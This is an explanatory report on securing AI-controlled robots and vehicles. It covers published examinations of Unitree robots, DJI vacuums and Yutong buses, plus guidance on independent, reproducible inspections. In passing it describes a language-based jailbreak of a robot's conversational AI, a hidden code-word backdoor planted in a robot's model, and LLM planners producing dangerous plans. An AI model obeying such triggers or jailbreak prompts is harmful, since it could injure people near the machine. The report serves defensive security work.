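# Security requirements for AI that senses and moves: independent inspection, access control and auditability

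## What is a cyber-physical AI system, and what does securing it require?

A cyber-physical AI system is a machine in which an AI component interprets sensor data or chooses actions that affect the physical world. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and factory lines that run on learned software. Most are a kind of operational technology (OT), programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes and devices, such as pumps, production lines and signals. AI adds a component whose behaviour nobody programmed line by line, and often a network connection to that component.

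Someone who breaks into a cyber-physical AI system may be able to make it move, whereas a break-in to an office computer usually results in lost data. In August 2026, for instance, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* described two routes to full control of a humanoid robot, one of which starts over Bluetooth. Securing such a machine requires controlling who and what can influence its movements, and being able to show afterwards who did.

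### From sensor to actuator

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic mechanism as a control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target and computes a command. An actuator, such as a motor, brake or valve, carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. Loops can nest, with one setting the target for another, and a cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

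In many new robots, the AI component runs in the outer, slower loop. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots that run on large language models, describes how this loop works. The model receives an instruction, such as "clean the kitchen", and a description of what the sensors show, then splits the job into a sequence of actions. Other software translates each action into hardware commands. After the robot acts, the model receives an updated description of the world and can check whether the action worked and change the plan.

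Commercial products divide the work in the same way. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind planning model that developers access over the internet and that hands movement to a lower-level model or a navigation program. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), covers a trial of this arrangement on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. One model tracked the workflow while another moved a humanoid's arms and hands, and together they sorted metal brackets with 96% success. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts.

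Networks enter the loop in more places than the link to the planner. Staff use screens and consoles to change targets and settings, and technicians use remote tools to diagnose faults. Updates replace the software itself. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, arrange all this in four layers:

- sensors, actuators and power supply;
- the operating system and the messaging software that connects the parts;
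- perception, planning and control;
- cloud services, fleet data, updates and remote diagnostics.

Their central observation is that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began. A falsified sensor reading can cause the planner to send a wrong command to the wheels, and so can a bad software update.

### A warehouse robot

One example is a warehouse robot that carries goods between shelves and packing stations, along aisles where people also walk. It has one lidar (a laser range sensor) and two cameras. A language model in the cloud plans its tasks, and an on-board motion controller turns the plans into wheel speeds. A separate safety controller, a simple device that engineers test on its own, can stop or limit the robot whatever the AI commands. The manufacturer can log in for remote support, and floor staff carry a wireless stop button. The company that runs the warehouse (the operator)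 bought the robot rather than building it.

The design is ordinary. *Quadrupped-Legged Robot Movement Plan Generation using Large Language Model* (2025) describes a four-legged robot in which a cloud-hosted language model wrote the movement plans while separate on-board computers handled perception and the motors.

The warehouse robot's top speed is 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, and it brakes at 2 m/s². From top speed it therefore needs 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 seconds to stop, and in that time it covers

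d = v² / 2a = 1.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 0.56 m.

The robot travels about 0.56 m after the brakes engage. Any delay before then adds v × t, or 15 cm for every tenth of a second, so if a stop command arrives one second late, the robot travels about 2.06 m. An intruder could cause that delay by slowing the wireless network, without altering any messages.

### Safety and security

Safety means that the machine does no physical harm, while security means that nobody reads, changes or interrupts its data and functions without authority. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, makes much the same distinction. Feng and colleagues point out that the traditional distinction, in which safety deals with random faults and security with deliberate attacks, fits moving machines badly.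 A stray reflection and an attacker's laser can produce the same false lidar reading and lead to the same collision.

Some security breaches don't affect safety. Someone who copies a warehouse robot's camera footage invades people's privacy but doesn't physically injure anyone. Changing or interrupting the robot's data can be dangerous, however, because safety equipment depends on correct settings and signals. Suppose the safety controller applies the brakes when the lidar detects something within 1 m, comfortably more than the 0.56 m the robot needs to stop. If someone with access reduces that setting to 0.3 m, the robot will reach the obstacle at about 1 m/s, even though the lidar, brakes and controller all work correctly. A safety assessment that considered only random faults would miss this problem because no component has failed.

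The best-documented real case did not involve AI. In 2017 intruders entered the computer network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, moved through its OT network and installed malware on the safety controllers meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware gave them complete remote control of those devices. Because of bugs in the malware, several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the intruders. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute, so few warehouses should expect such a capable attacker. But the plant had separate safety controllers, as the warehouse robot does, and this separation gave little protection once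 the intruders could reach them over the network.

### Four sources of trouble

An outside attacker starts with no legitimate access. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots. That seems right for the warehouse, because Bluetooth gives an attacker access to one robot from nearby, whereas a stolen support password might give access to every robot of that model from anywhere.

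Insiders, such as a shift supervisor, a maintenance contractor or a software engineer who still has access rights from a previous job, already have access and can do damage through carelessness as easily as through malice. An AI agent that dispatches robots under a manager's login is also an insider for practical purposes. Sébastien Cano of the security company Thales told Fortune (2026) that insider risk now extends to automated systems "that have been trusted too quickly".

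The manufacturer usually keeps access to the system because somebody has to fix faults and supply updates. But this exposes the operator to the manufacturer's own security weaknesses, which the operator cannot fix. CISA and its partners also warn that a foreign supplier's government may direct it to act against a customer's interests.

Finally, the AI component can go wrong without an intruder. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as robot planners. In one example, a robot is told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table and putting it in a drawer both achieve the goal, but only the drawer is safe. The researchers did not tell the models which actions were dangerous, and they checked each plan with fixed logical rules instead of asking another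 AI to judge. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of tasks, but it produced dangerous plans on more than 28%.

They also found a simple relation behind the results:

S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of tasks for which the model finds a workable plan, SI is the share on which it avoids danger (whether or not the plan works), and S is the share on which it does both. For the best planner, S is 0.996 × 0.716, or about 71%. Across the 18 open models, F ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% while SI stayed between 38% and 57%, so the bigger models completed more tasks safely mainly because they completed more tasks. Three proprietary reasoning models did clearly better on SI, at 71% to 81%. The best planner's 28% danger rate doesn't predict how often a current robot would hurt someone, because the dangers include breaches of privacy and etiquette as well as injuries, and the newest models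 tested date from 2025. The results are decent evidence that planning and avoiding danger are separate abilities, and that a buyer who tests only a model's planning learns little about whether it avoids danger.

People can also mislead the component on purpose. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* (2026) describes how marks on a stop sign can cause a vision system to classify it as a speed limit. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in a robot's AI model so that a single code word could make the robot cause harm. Resistance to deceptively worded requests is improving quickly. 凤凰网 reports that the Gemini 4 Argon model scored 99.5% on a Google DeepMind test of harmful requests disguised as innocent ones, against 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. That test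 does not cover altered signs or triggers planted during training.

The developers do not offer these models as safety devices. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. The models can also detect a person entering the work area and stop, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says this feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The warehouse robot therefore has a separate safety controller.

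### The December 2025 guidance

Government agencies have reached the same view. CISA published its *Principles* on 3 December 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco, several security companies and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed. The agencies address owners and operators of critical infrastructure and concentrate on machine learning, language models and AI agents. They ask owners and operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether they need AI in their OT at all, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also give brief advice on network design, logging and what to demand of vendors.

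The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty, so following it is voluntary. It may not be intended for warehouse companies.

The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they are unreliable and, in particular, tend to produce plausible but false output. For the warehouse robot, this means the cloud model may choose which shelf to visit next, but the safety controller must decide whether the robot can keep moving when someone steps into the aisle.

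The line is hard to maintain in practice. The agencies expected language models mostly in business systems, perhaps working on data exported from the OT network, with smaller predictive models closer to the machinery. In the warehouse, however, a language model is part of the system that commands the robot. Many ordinary planning decisions also affect safety, as the knife example shows. If the model's plan puts a pallet in front of a fire exit, the robot will carry it there slowly, without touching anyone, so nothing will trigger the safety controller.

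### Five requirements

Five requirements, taken together, address most of this:

1. A body that neither built nor runs the robot, and whose income does not depend on the result, inspects it by a method precise enough that a second inspection of the same configuration should give the same finding.
2. The operator maintains a connection register, which lists every network link with its endpoints, purpose, direction and owner.
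3. Every sensor and every override control (any means by which a person or outside system can stop, slow, redirect or take over the machine) has an owner, a named role that answers for it and has the authority to maintain, restrict or disable it.
4. Each person, program and device gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.
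5. Authorised outsiders can reconstruct and verify what the robot sensed, decided and did, and who changed it, from logs that reveal any later alteration or deletion.

The register, assigned ownership and least privilege work poorly one at a time. If the register omits the manufacturer's support link, the inspector cannot test it, and the operator gets a report that is accurate about what was tested but omits a connection the warehouse robot has. If the register includes the link but nobody owns it, nobody is responsible for closing it when the support contract ends. Least privilege depends on both the register and ownership, because the operator has to know what the link is for before limiting its permissions to that purpose, and someone needs the authority to refuse the manufacturer broader access.

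Logs, in turn, depend on permissions. If six support technicians share one account with full permissions, the log will show that "support" changed the stopping distance at 02:14, but not which technician did it. Any of them might also have been able to delete the entry. Good logs also help with inspection. A record of actual network traffic will reveal a link that is missing from the register, and a record of software versions and settings lets a second inspector confirm that they haven't changed since the first inspection.

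These measures let the operator limit in advance which places and functions the model's commands can reach, and find out afterwards whether a bad plan came from the model, a false sensor reading or somebody who had changed the instructions. They do not improve the model's judgement, so a language model with minimal permissions and excellent logs can still put a pallet in front of the fire exit.

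## What have outside examinations of robots and vehicles found?

Since 2025, several outsiders have examined commercial robots and vehicles and published the results. They include university researchers, a security company, a man who wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller, and Oslo's public transport operator. Nearly all the weaknesses they reported were in the setup software, phone apps and servers around the machine rather than in its AI.

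### Ten weaknesses in a robot dog

The Go2 is a four-legged robot from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, cheap enough for universities and hobbyists to buy. In December 2025 a team from Shandong University and City University of Hong Kong published a study of the whole product. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, recorded the robot's wireless traffic, took apart the code of its phone app, sent altered requests to Unitree's cloud service, tried forbidden prompts on the conversational AI and probed the hardware ports. They describe no help from Unitree, so their access was roughly that of a skilled customer. They found ten weaknesses:

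- **Wireless setup and networking (five).** Every Go2 used the same encryption key, and the app opened each setup session with the same predictable message, so someone nearby could pose as the owner's app. That key also protected the owner's Wi-Fi password. The app accepted any server's identity certificate, genuine or forged, and the robot's internal computer had a default password that Unitree never required owners to change.
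- **AI, app and cloud (four).** The AI produced insults and other unsafe dialogue in Chinese that it refused to produce in English. Other apps on the owner's phone could pass commands to the robot. The cloud service gave an unclaimed robot to whoever claimed it first, and an attacker could cancel the real owner's claim.
- **Firmware (one).** Anyone who could plug in a cable could copy the robot's built-in software and replace it.

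Only one of the ten concerns the AI model, and it has the weakest evidence of physical danger. Huang and colleagues recorded offensive speech. They argue that the same trick could put a robot into an unsafe mode if spoken requests can start movements, but they describe no test in which this happened.

The default password matters more, because it gives an intruder on the same network full access to the robot's main computer. With the same access to the warehouse robot, an intruder could rewrite the software that sets its wheel speeds. The separate safety controller would still limit the robot, as long as nobody can change the controller's settings from that computer.

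Huang and colleagues call all ten weaknesses previously undocumented, but at least the shared key was not, because other researchers had published an identical key months earlier. Two groups have now reported it, which makes the finding less novel but more reliable. Huang and colleagues do not mention warning Unitree, receiving a reply or any fix.

### Taking over a robot through its setup

The earlier researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, had already found an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, the Go2's predecessor, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Without logging in, anyone who found the service could see where the robots were and watch live video from those that were online.

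Their next finding, which they named UniPwn, was a flaw in how a new robot receives Wi-Fi details from its owner over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that the robot didn't properly check what it received, so someone within Bluetooth range could gain full control. The flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware according to *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database.

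Makris and Finisterre warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby without any human help. Their published demonstration only rebooted a robot, so the spreading attack was still a prediction. They had contacted Unitree in May 2025. Unitree stopped answering in July, and they went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would soon send updates. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the two had also tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police, who were testing a Go2, but that the police ignored them.

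A year later another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, spent about three months re-examining the G1 and found the two routes to full control of a humanoid that The Hacker News described in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains both. One starts from the local network and exploits a chat service that accepts files without checking them properly. The other uses Bluetooth, and in 2026 it apparently required a key for the particular robot, an improvement on one key for the whole fleet. But Unitree's cloud service would unlock that key for any customer with a free account, without checking that the customer owned the robot. The attacker could then exploit a memory error in the robot's Bluetooth software to take full control.

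Laflamme tried the robot-to-robot attack on two G1s in the same room. The test gives the 2025 warning some support, but a test of two robots can't show much about how far an attack would spread through a warehouse with fifty. Laflamme also warned that an intruder could switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

This time Unitree cooperated. It added the missing ownership check within about two months of the report and paid $5,000 in rewards, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The flaws in the robot's own firmware are harder to fix. According to SC Media, nobody had publicly verified a corrected firmware release for the G1 EDU, the research version, when the findings came out on 27 August. Owners therefore did not know which software version would fix the flaws.

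### Data leaving a humanoid

A robot can send data out of a building without being hacked. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, investigated what the G1 transmits in normal use. The examination included dismantling a robot, extracting its complete file system and, on 9 September 2025, recording ten minutes of outgoing data from two of its programs before it was encrypted.

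The robot connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting up. Every five minutes it sent a status report of about 4.5 kilobytes, containing battery readings, joint positions and temperatures, the robot's orientation, and a list of running software. Mayoral-Vilches found no notice to the owner, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

The report's abstract lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted, but in a shorter paper on the same work, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025, *Cybersecurity AI*) say their limited inspection did not let them confirm this. The robot did record sound continuously for its own internal use, and it contained software that can stream video to the cloud.

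The report's own numbers help here. Over the ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to the other, 214,679 in all. The average rate was therefore

214,679 × 8 / 600 ≈ 2,900 bits per second,

which is far too little for video and probably too little for continuous sound. The report also gives a steady rate of 1.03 million bits per second to the main server. At that rate the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes to it in ten minutes, some 400 times the number of bytes counted, so the higher figure probably describes short bursts. The byte counts leave out a third connection, which serves the chat feature. The recording is good evidence that status data left without the owner's knowledge. It is not evidence that the robot was sending its owner's conversations to anyone.

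Unitree's reply was close to this narrower reading. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) summarises the company's position that the robots send only serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. In a longer extract in PC Gamer, Unitree denies collecting private data without authorisation. Most of the captured content could be described as health status, but Mayoral-Vilches says the servers are in China.

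Mayoral-Vilches also called the G1's security architecture probably the most elaborate yet seen in a commercial robot, grading it B+ in one chapter and B in another. That assessment relies on a comparison in which the G1 is listed as having no hardcoded secrets, although the same report describes an encryption key shared by every G1. Alias also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, because it develops an AI security tool and the report argues that only such tools can defend against compromised humanoids. The measurements don't depend on that argument, but the argument needs support from someone who doesn't sell such tools.

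### One login and thousands of homes

The Romo, a robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI, carries cameras, microphones and mapping sensors. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, used an AI coding assistant to work out how his Romo communicated with DJI's servers so that he could drive it with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch and listen inside strangers' homes and retrieve their floor plans, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). TechSpot puts the number of devices above 10,000. The flaw also affected some DJI power stations, which may account for the difference.

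According to an earlier DroneXL article (2026), DJI's server accepted Azdoufal's own valid login but did not limit which devices' messages that login could receive. He received more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorisation, which determines what that person may reach. DJI's server authenticated users without checking their authorisation, as did Unitree's cloud service when it unlocked robots' keys for any customer.

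DJI responded that the connection was encrypted. Encryption protects data from interception in transit, but here the server sent readable data to the wrong customer. The warehouse robot could have the same fault. Another of the manufacturer's customers might then use a valid login to watch its cameras or send it down an aisle, without breaking into anything at the warehouse.

Who found the flaw first is in dispute. DJI states in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that its staff identified the problem in late January during a routine review, that two outside researchers later reported the same thing, and that it has found no evidence of misuse. DJI began a two-stage fix on 8 February, according to *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice from Azerbaijan's computer emergency team. But Keller, writing for the Swiss retailer Digitec, notes that the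 first patch left the gap open. A second patch closed it by 11 February, after Azdoufal and the news site The Verge had contacted DJI. Both accounts may be true, in which case DJI found the flaw itself, thought it had fixed it, and learned from an outsider that it hadn't.

DJI later confirmed a $30,000 reward to a researcher it did not name, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the payment email. By late February, DJI had fixed a separate flaw that let people bypass a vacuum's PIN.

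The Romo also held three security certifications when DJI published its account. DJI does not say when they were issued or whether the certifiers tested the server. If they were issued before the discovery, a stranger could look through the robot's camera even though it was certified.

### A bus that its manufacturer could reach

In August 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, took two of its electric buses into a mountain to test them in isolation from outside networks. One was a new Yutong from China and the other a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. Bus-News names Tor Indstøy, a risk specialist at the telecoms company Telenor, among those who helped. The test was not fully independent because Ruter was examining its own fleet, but the company did not build the buses and had no obvious reason to report favourably on them.

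Ruter tested whether the buses' cameras could spy on people and whether the manufacturer, Yutong, could interfere with the vehicles. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* rules out spying through the cameras because they have no internet connection. Ruter also found that Yutong could access each bus remotely for software updates and diagnostics. This access ran over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. It did not report that anyone could steer a bus remotely, and the buses have human drivers, as Fortune (2025) points out. The plausible danger is that a fleet could be disabled.

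Yutong replied that it complies with the applicable laws, regulations and industry standards, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. That may well be true, but it doesn't contradict Ruter's finding, because a manufacturer can comply with the law and still have access to its buses for maintenance.

All outside communication with the bus's critical functions passes through one point, so Ruter can cut it off there. Ruter can also delay incoming signals and inspect an update before the bus receives it. Specialists had separately found flaws in an update platform that Yutong uses, but the platform's provider had already fixed them. Ruter promised stricter security requirements in its next purchases.

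Other countries then checked their own fleets. In Denmark, the transport authority Movia had 469 Chinese-made buses, 262 of them from Yutong. British officials concluded in January 2026 that remote disabling was technically possible, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute. A government letter that June was more reassuring. As Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises it, England has about 600 Yutong buses out of 30,000, their update procedures meet government expectations, and technicians install the updates in workshops instead of remotely. The two British statements are compatible because a bus can have a remote link that nobody uses for updates. Knowing how updates are normally installed therefore does little to reassure an operator worried about that link.

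### Causes compared

The table sorts the six examinations by four kinds of cause. "None reported" means the examiners described no weakness of that kind, but they may not have looked for one.

| Case | Undocumented connection | Excess permission | Shared or weak credential | Missing record | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2, December 2025 | None reported | Any app on the owner's phone could pass on commands | One key for all units; default password | Owner cannot verify that the software is unaltered | University team (Huang and colleagues) |
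| Unitree setup flaw (UniPwn), 2025 | None reported | Data sent during setup could run with full control | One key for several models | None reported | Two security researchers (Makris and Finisterre) |
| Unitree G1 data, 2025 | Status reports to outside servers without notice | Any program on the robot could read its private key | One configuration key for all units | Owner gets no notice of what the robot sends | Security company (Mayoral-Vilches) |
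| Unitree G1 takeover, 2026 | None reported | Any customer account could unlock another robot's key | One key for both Bluetooth and remote control | None reported | Security researcher (Laflamme) |
| DJI Romo, 2026 | None; the cloud link was a known feature | One customer's login reached other customers' vacuums | None; the login was valid | Outsiders cannot check DJI's access records | A customer; DJI says its staff found it first |
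| Yutong bus, 2025 | Mobile link; Ruter does not say whether Yutong had disclosed it | Manufacturer could reach the power controls | None reported | Operator could not see updates before they arrived | The operator (Ruter) |

Excess permission is the only cause that appears in every row. Undisclosed connections get more press attention, but only the G1's status reports and the older Go1 service clearly qualify. A perfect connection register would have listed the Romo's cloud link with the right endpoints and a sensible purpose, but the flaw would have remained. To find it, someone had to log in as one customer and request another customer's data.

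The shared keys increase the damage from any single discovery, because a person who extracts one can attack every robot that uses it instead of only one robot. The manufacturer cannot then solve the problem by replacing a single unit.

No regulator or certification body appears in the last column. Most of the people who found the flaws chose the machine themselves and worked on it for as long as they liked, and Azdoufal wasn't looking for a flaw.

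### What published examinations cannot show

Four of the six cases concern Unitree. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on the company mainly because its robots are available and affordable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey that compares six robot platforms, describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as widely regarded as the security benchmark and Unitree's robots as having serious flaws across the fleet. That ranking may be correct, but a robot that few outsiders can afford to dismantle will have fewer published flaws whatever its quality, so a buyer can't conclude from a short list of flaws that a robot is secure.

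Clean results also tend to go unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each examine a different robot and 20 of them find a serious flaw. If all 20 publish, but only 2 of the other 80 do, readers will see 22 reports, 91% of which describe a serious flaw, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows the real proportions for robots, so published examinations cannot show how common such flaws are. As a small example, Ruter's statement has two sentences on the Dutch bus, a VDL, which Ruter calls "not that interesting" because it has no remote updates. The comparison was uneven anyway, since one bus was new and the other was three years old. A vehicle without remote updates also needs a workshop visit for every security fix.

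Rewards and reputations also give examiners a reason to describe the worst thing a flaw could lead to. Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the other one, and an examiner who finds nothing usually earns nothing. These incentives don't make the findings false, and several are easy for a second team to check, but readers should separate what somebody did to a robot from what somebody could do next.

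Showing that remote access is possible also does not show that anyone has used it. Ruter found a way for Yutong to stop a bus but reported no case of Yutong doing so. Some retellings lose this distinction. RSIS writes that Ruter judged the buses a national security risk, whereas Ruter's own statement describes something that could "in theory" happen. Findings of no misuse can also be uncertain. DJI found no evidence that anyone misused the Romo data and attributes the activity it saw mainly to researchers' tests, but only DJI holds the records behind that conclusion, so Azdoufal could not have confirmed or refuted it from the outside. Similarly, a ten-minute recording of a G1 cannot establish what the robot sends later or after an update.

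Finally, each examination describes particular machines running particular software. Unitree's cloud service behaved differently after a fix in the summer of 2026, and a Yutong bus in Oslo may have a different update arrangement from one in Leeds. An operator who reads about a flaw in "the G1" still has to check whether its own robot has it. That requires the version number, the settings and enough detail to repeat the test.

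## What makes an inspection independent and repeatable?

The outsiders who examined the Unitree robots, the Romo and the Oslo buses each chose their own methods, which makes it hard to compare their results or apply them to another machine. An operator who commissions an inspection can choose the method in advance. The value of the result then depends on whether anyone with a stake in it could have influenced it, and whether a second team would reach the same result.

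### Who controls the inspector

An inspector's independence depends on who selects, pays, instructs and can dismiss them, and on who decides what becomes public. If the warehouse robot's manufacturer hires a test firm, the manufacturer has all of these powers. It can pick a lenient firm, leave the cloud service out of the scope, publish only a favourable summary and hire someone else next year, so the result can be misleading even if nobody lies.

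The operator has more reason to look for faults, but may not want to hear about them after buying forty robots. Uninvited researchers answer to nobody, but they usually get no help from the manufacturer. A better arrangement divides control over the inspector. An insurer or trade body could assign the inspector, and the operator could pay a fixed fee in advance. The contract could prohibit dismissing the inspector before the report is finished and specify what the inspector will publish. Economists have tried something similar with pollution auditors.

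The main international standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC 17020, covers part of this. According to ISO (2026), the current edition is the third, published in March 2026, and it replaces the old Types A, B and C with two classes, Type A and Type non-A. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause guide from Australia's accreditation body, sets out the difference:

- A **Type A** body must be independent of the parties involved, including purchasers and regulators. It may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the item it inspects or any competing item. It also may not belong to a company that does, or have links to one that could influence the outcome, for example through shared owners, board members or contracts.
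- A **Type non-A** body is any other inspection body that meets the standard. It must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person normally may not both build or maintain an item and inspect it.

A manufacturer's own laboratory or the operator's security team can therefore qualify as non-A. Both must still be impartial, because the new edition requires impartiality of every body and treats independence separately, according to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026).

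For the warehouse robot, the operator should ask for a Type A inspection body, but Type A status has limits. The standard forbids paying inspection staff in a way that influences results, yet the client can still choose the body, pay it and use a different one next time. The body must tell the client in advance what it intends to make public, and must keep everything else confidential unless the client agrees or the law requires disclosure. A Type A inspector could therefore find a dangerous flaw in the robot and tell only the manufacturer that hired it.

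Buyers should also check which edition of ISO/IEC 17020 an inspector's accreditation refers to. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, gives inspection bodies three years from 27 March 2026 to move from the 2012 edition to the new one, so both will be in use until 2029.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

In measurement, repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it repeats a test with the same equipment and setup. Reproducibility means that a different team, with its own equipment, gets the same result.

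Suppose an inspector measures the warehouse robot's braking distance three times and gets 0.55, 0.56 and 0.57 m. The test is repeatable, but a second team then measures 0.71 m. Perhaps the second team started measuring when it sent the stop command, while the first started when the brakes engaged. A tenth of a second between those two moments would account for the whole difference. In that case, both teams worked carefully, but the written method left out when to start measuring.

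An operator needs reproducibility more than repeatability, because a team can keep repeating its own mistake. Reproducibility also partly makes up for weak independence. If a manufacturer's laboratory publishes a method that anyone can follow, a sceptical customer can check the result.

### The procedure, step by step

The inspector first freezes the configuration by recording exactly what the robot consists of and preventing changes until the tests end. For the warehouse robot, the record lists the serial numbers of the lidar, cameras and controllers, every software version, the identity of the cloud model and its standing instructions, and settings such as the safety controller's 1 m stopping distance. The inspector also records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the robot differs from the description supplied, the standard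 requires the inspector to record the mismatch and contact the client before continuing.

For an inspection, the hardware matters as much as the software. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, treats software auditability as carrying over unchanged from ordinary AI governance, and hardware auditability as a need with no counterpart there. Two robots with the same model number may contain lidars from different suppliers, so a test of one robot may not apply to the other.

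The inspector and the client then agree on the scope. It should include the phone app, the cloud service and the manufacturer's support link, where outsiders have found most of the published weaknesses. It should also include trials of the whole machine. Yang and colleagues cite a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after its perception software misinterpreted the situation and its planner pulled over instead of staying still. A test of the planner alone might have found nothing wrong, since pulling over could have been a sensible response to the perception software's output.

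The parties also agree on how much access the inspector gets. An inspector with a customer's access has only what any buyer gets. An operator can add accounts, settings and logs, and a cooperative manufacturer can add source code and design documents. More access usually produces more findings per day of work, but less access better shows what a stranger could do. The report must state the level of access, because a clean result with customer access is weaker evidence than one with the source code. The operator cannot authorise an attack on somebody else's server, so the manufacturer and the cloud company must give written permission for theirs.

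An inspection also needs fixed tests. One published source of these is Alias Robotics' *The Robot Security Framework (RSF)* (2018). It covers a robot's physical, network, firmware and application layers, and gives an objective, a rationale and a method for each criterion. In one test, the inspector disables a critical component, such as a safety sensor, and checks whether the robot stops, the operator gets an immediate alert and the log records the event. On the warehouse robot, the inspector would unplug the lidar. Another test looks for default passwords, which the Go2 robot dog had.

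The framework's developers last changed it in December 2018, before language models planned robots' work, so it is now mainly useful for the conventional parts of a robot. It also leaves some details to the inspector. For example, the password test involves trying "commonly used passwords" but doesn't list them, so two teams could try different passwords and reach opposite conclusions about the same robot. Each team has to record which passwords it tried and from which network.

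Fixed tests find only the kinds of fault that somebody anticipated. In the RSF's access-control test, the inspector records an authorised user's requests, then resends them after logging out and again as a user with fewer rights. DJI's server might have passed that test, because its fault appeared when one customer requested the data of another with equal rights. So after the fixed tests, the inspector spends an agreed number of days on open-ended attack testing, looking for any way to make the robot move, stop or reveal data without authority.

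Two teams will not find exactly the same things this way, but others can reproduce each finding if the inspector records every step that led to it. The report should also state how many people worked on the inspection and for how long. Laflamme needed about three months to find the two routes into the G1, so finding nothing after three days would have been little evidence that it was secure.

If the budget allows two separate teams, their overlap gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one team finds 8 flaws, the other finds 6, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws there are, the total is

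8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

Together the teams have found 10 flaws, so about 2 remain. The real number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, but both teams tend to find the easy ones.

Throughout the inspection, the inspector keeps raw evidence such as video, network recordings, logs and the exact inputs. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspection bodies to keep both the original and the amended version of any record, with the date. Raw evidence lets others correct the conclusions. For example, the byte counts in the 2025 report on the G1 let readers see that its higher transmission rate could not have been steady.

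The inspector then grades each finding by a rule agreed before the tests, so nobody can bargain over the grade afterwards. A sensible rule combines the worst harm the inspector demonstrated with the access an attacker would need. On the warehouse robot, a support login that can reduce the stopping distance would get the highest grade, because it could lead to a collision and works from anywhere. A flaw that lets someone standing beside the robot copy its battery readings would get the lowest.

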